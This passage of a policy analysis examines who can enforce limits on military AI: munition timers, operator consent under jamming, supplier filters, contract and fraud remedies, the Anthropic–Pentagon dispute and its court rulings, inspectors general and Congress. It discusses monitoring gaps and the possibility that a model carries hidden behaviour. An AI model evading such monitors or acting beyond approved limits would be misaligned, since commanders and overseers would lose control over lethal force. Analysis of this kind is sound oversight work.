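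Some of the munition's bounds have to change for each mission because the commander chooses a new area. The chip could hold fixed maximums of 30 minutes and 100 square kilometres, and let operators enter any smaller values. But a fault in the chip's program would be slow to correct. If a technician needs half an hour to open a munition and replace the chip, correcting all 4,000 takes 2,000 hours. The army could instead allow signed updates to the monitor, with the signing key held by a different office from the one that updates the recognition model. That would be faster, but the limit would then depend on how well that office protects its key.

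### Jamming against operator consent

A munition that needs an operator's signal to attack cannot attack when an enemy jams the radio link. An enemy with enough jammers could stop every such munition without shooting one down, so armies have a reason to want weapons that can attack without the signal.

The US Navy faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. According to the Columbia University history, it did not put permissive action links on its weapons at sea, partly because communication with submarines is difficult. Instead, a launch required several keys and most of the crew had to take part. The Navy later added a separate control system to its submarines. A munition has no crew to act as a check when the signal is lost, so the operator has to consent before the link fails.

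The army could let the munition finish an attack on a vehicle that the operator has already marked, as long as the vehicle stays in view. But if the vehicle disappears behind a barn, the munition has to find it again. The invented contract allows a gap of at most three seconds, in which a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 42 metres. In 30 seconds the truck can travel 417 metres, so the munition would have to search a circle of about 55 hectares instead of half a hectare, and might find several similar trucks there. A short gap makes more attacks fail under jamming, but a long one means the munition is in effect choosing a target by itself.

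### Government control against the supplier's safeguards

Under NSPM-11, suppliers must be unable to block or degrade AI that troops depend on unless the government approves. A factory-fitted timer complies, because the army ordered it and the seller cannot operate it after delivery. A release code also complies if a military headquarters holds it, but not if the seller can withhold it during an operation.

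Cloud filters are harder to reconcile with the memorandum. A supplier that can update a classifier overnight could, deliberately or by mistake, make a planning tool reject requests it accepted the day before. The department could approve each filter and require notice of every change. It could also run the filters on its own computers and control the settings. The filters would then still restrict officers using the tool, but the supplier could no longer rely on them to restrain the department, because the department could switch them off.

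## Who can enforce a limit once the system is in use?

The buyer enforces limits on what a supplier delivers and has strong legal tools to do so. The supplier has to enforce limits on what the military does with the product, and must do so against its own customer, which is also the government and controls the classified records.

### When the supplier breaks the limit

Under a standard US contract, the government may inspect and test a product before accepting it. If the invented munition's 30-minute timer fails, the army can reject the batch, demand repairs, pay less or withhold payment. If the seller can't fix the fault, the army can end the contract for default and charge the seller the extra cost of buying elsewhere. Once the army accepts the batch, it loses most of these rights, but it can still act on hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes.

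A seller can owe more under fraud law. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government for goods that break an important requirement can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a seller faked the timer tests and all 4,000 munitions, worth $18 million, proved useless, it could owe $54 million before penalties. Employees who sue on the government's behalf can receive up to 30 per cent of the money recovered, so they have a reason to report fraud.

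The army can weaken its case by ignoring violations of a limit. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying when it knows a requirement has been violated, that is strong evidence the requirement was not important. If officers keep accepting munitions they know have faulty timers, a later fraud claim over those timers will probably fail.

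### When the military breaks the limit

Suppose an AI company's contract bars its model from assigning a target to a weapon until a person has approved that target. The company then learns that a headquarters has skipped the approvals for three weeks.

Under a standard contract, the company would first send a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the department in the dispute. On a large claim, the officer has 60 days to decide or to set a date for a decision. The company then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Meanwhile, as Tillipman explains, it typically has to keep performing the contract, and the usual remedy is money. The company could stop work and argue that the department's breach excused it, but if a judge later disagreed, the company would be in default.

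Damages are also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. The department has paid its fees, so the company may have lost nothing that a judge can measure. The people whom the headquarters attacked are not parties to the contract. The board and the court generally cannot order the military to stop the forbidden use of the model.

This procedure does not apply to other transaction agreements. The parties may copy it, choose an arbitrator or leave out dispute terms altogether. According to Tillipman, Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an other transaction agreement, and OpenAI has not said what type of agreement it has. A supplier could ask for a term that suspends a disputed use within 24 hours while an arbitrator with a security clearance decides, though the Pentagon would probably call that a veto.

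The government can also end a standard contract "for convenience", which means it can stop the work even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It pays the supplier for the work already done, a reasonable profit on that work and the costs of closing down, but not the profit it expected on the rest. A supplier that complains about a breach therefore risks having its contract lawfully ended. Under an other transaction agreement, the government's right to end the agreement for convenience depends on the terms.

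A supplier may have its own right to terminate the contract, as OpenAI says it does. But termination comes after the forbidden use has happened, and it withdraws the model from every user, including those who followed the rules. It may also fail in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

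### Limits that pass through a prime contractor

If the model reaches the military inside another company's product, the AI company has even less power. Its licence is with the prime contractor, and a subcontractor generally cannot bring a claim against the government unless the prime sponsors it. To sponsor a claim, the prime would have to accuse its own customer on behalf of a supplier it could replace.

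Much of the military's use of Claude was through platforms run by other companies, such as Palantir's Maven. Those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic's most direct complaint would have been against the company running the platform, even if that company had done nothing except run the software.

Even asking questions carried a risk for Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the court's opinion at length, press reports in the case said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's software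 would keep working. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had told the department, before the department excluded it, that it had no objection to that use.

### Who would notice a breach?

A supplier can complain only about a breach it knows of. Anthropic could not see military users' prompts. Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt. But according to the same court, Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the feature could not block anything. Government or contractor computers might therefore have held evidence of a breach without the company knowing.

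A contract could give those records to an independent auditor with a security clearance, who would tell the supplier only how many breaches had occurred. Suppose users send a million prompts a month and 100 of them break the rules. An auditor who reads 3,000 prompts at random has about a 26 per cent chance of finding any of the 100, and would have to read nearly 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Reading the prompts with the highest risk scores would take far less work if the scores are accurate.

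OpenAI is better placed because it runs its models on its own cloud service and has staff with security clearances involved. But those employees are not allowed to share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance, who could include the executives and lawyers deciding whether to complain.

Secrecy can also prevent a court from settling the dispute. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies argued that the Navy had caused delays to a stealth aircraft by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they stood when the lawsuit began, so neither could recover the money it claimed. A supplier alleging misuse of its model in a secret operation could end up in the same position.

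A supplier may know little about how its system is used. During the 2026 US war with Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Claude was reportedly generating proposed targets in that campaign through Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits.

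His second point follows from his definition of the limit, which covered weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. A program that proposes a target for an officer to approve falls outside it, however bad the proposal is. Even if Anthropic had seen every prompt, its contract would have given it no grounds to complain. A supplier worried about such errors would need a different term, such as a maximum error rate or a duty to report serious incidents. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike.

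### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's case is the main legal test so far of what can happen to a supplier that insists on limits. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were already in place when the Pentagon signed its two-year agreement with the company in July 2025. The Pentagon had also given the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

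On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the department formally excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two laws and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

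The agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court.

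The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the other law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied the law. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the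 company might tamper with a future version.

A month later, however, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lin's ruling did not prevent this, because it left the department free to choose its suppliers and end contracts lawfully.

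Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the courts decided about contractual limits

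The two courts applied different laws, which explains part of their disagreement.

| Question | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, the law concerns covert sabotage | No |
| Why did the department exclude Anthropic? | To punish public criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term |
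| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a later chance was enough |
| Result | Exclusion set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts still disagree about why officials acted and whether Anthropic received fair treatment, and the wording of the laws does not explain this disagreement.

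The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 procurement security law. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and could use that control to deny the military a function. Anthropic's inability to alter a deployed copy did not change the majority's conclusion, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, noted that neighbouring words in the law include "sabotage" and argued that "manipulate" must also mean something deceptive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

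Testing cannot prove that a new model lacks a hidden behaviour, so the majority's technical concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models. In the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic's insistence on the limits, which it had stated openly, set it apart from other suppliers.

The lawsuits concerned the punishment that followed a failed negotiation. Nobody had accused the Pentagon of breaking Anthropic's terms, so neither court decided whether the military must obey a limit it has accepted. The courts also didn't decide who interprets an agreed limit when its meaning is unclear, or whether a judge could order the military to respect one.

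Both courts accept that the department may refuse a limit and buy elsewhere, but they differ on what else it may do to the supplier. If the September ruling stands, a company that insists on a limit risks exclusion even as a subcontractor. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim in its petition that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

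The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, takes the Pentagon's side. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but a weaker one for Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed that ban.

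### Commanders and military law

A commander who learns that a unit is skipping approvals can stop the practice within minutes, faster than any court could act. A service member who disobeys a lawful order or neglects a duty can face a court-martial under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

Someone still has to copy a supplier's limit from the contract into orders or rules of engagement. If the limit appears only in an agreement held by a contracting office, an operator who breaks it has probably committed no offence and may never have heard of it. Similarly, the directive requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its approval, but this protects nobody if the approval document never reaches the unit.

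Military law is also poorly suited to mistakes people make while following the rules. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had obeyed its rules of engagement. If a senior commander orders a unit to skip the approvals, the people best placed to enforce the limit have broken it themselves.

### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and misconduct from outside the chain of command. The office can examine classified records and interview staff, so it could find out whether a headquarters had broken a limit that the supplier could not monitor. Contractors' employees can report to it, and the law protects them from retaliation if they disclose gross mismanagement of a contract or a violation of law related to one. A breach of a supplier's usage policy might not count as either.

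An inspector general can recommend that the department stop a practice but cannot order it to. The secretary of defense may also block an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security, though Congress must receive notice within 30 days. The office also has limited independence from the president. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

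GAO works for Congress, so it doesn't depend on the president in this way, but it too can only recommend changes.

### What Congress must be told

Two recent defence laws require the department to keep Congress informed about autonomous weapons. Under the law for fiscal year 2024, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. If officials have completed the update that the White House ordered in June, the committees should know about it even if the public does not. The law for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those for which officials waived the senior review. The 30-day waiver notice in the AGORA database would reach Congress sooner than the annual report.

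Congress learns from these reports what officials have approved, but much less about how units use it. If a commander let a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets without seeking approval, there would be no approval to report. A language model that only recommends targets would probably not appear in the reports either, since it falls outside the directive. Parts of the reports can also be classified, and members of Congress may read those parts but not discuss them in public.

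Several proposals in 2026 would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 includes a provision, added by Senator Mark Kelly, that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong safeguards in the final act.

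None of these proposals had become law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill that the full House had passed with a Senate version that had cleared only its committee. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and at that stage they often drop provisions that appear in only one version.

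The Senate draft would require autonomous weapons to record how they selected targets, which could matter more for enforcement than a general statement about human authority. An inspector can use the record to see whether a drone attacked a truck that no person had selected, instead of having to rely on the memories of the people under investigation.

Congress's strongest tool is its power to forbid the department to spend money on a particular use, such as letting a language model assign targets without approval. An official who spends money despite such a ban can violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries disciplinary and criminal penalties. Prosecutions are extremely rare, but the official personally bears the risk of punishment, whereas taxpayers pay the damages when the department breaks a contract.

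Using these powers also requires some cooperation from the department. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

### Do these remedies come too late?

Tillipman would leave these questions to Congress and the courts. Judges can act quickly when they have to. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued.

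That speed may be misleading, however. Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done to it, because the president had announced it on social media, and it could show its own injury. A person harmed by a secret use of AI may not know that a model was involved or which contract covered it.

Victims of US military strikes may also be unable to challenge them in US courts. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued, but in 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled that courts could not second-guess the decision to attack. A US court would probably give the same answer to the families of children killed in Minab, even if they could prove that software had chosen the target.

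How much a court's delay matters depends on how the system is used. Suppose a headquarters breaks its limit by letting a model launch 50 attacks a day. If a court acted as fast as Lin did, in 17 days, the model would already have launched 850 attacks. In the 200 days the D.C. Circuit took to rule on Anthropic's case, the model would have launched 10,000. A later ruling cannot undo those attacks. But an unlawful surveillance programme may run for years, so a ruling after 200 days can still protect people from most of it.

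Penalties imposed after a breach can also deter officials, but only if they expect someone to find it. Courts and Congress are therefore more useful against surveillance that leaves records than against a single strike in a classified operation. For a strike, the limit has to work before the weapon fires, through either a lock the unit cannot remove or an officer with the authority and time to stop the attack.
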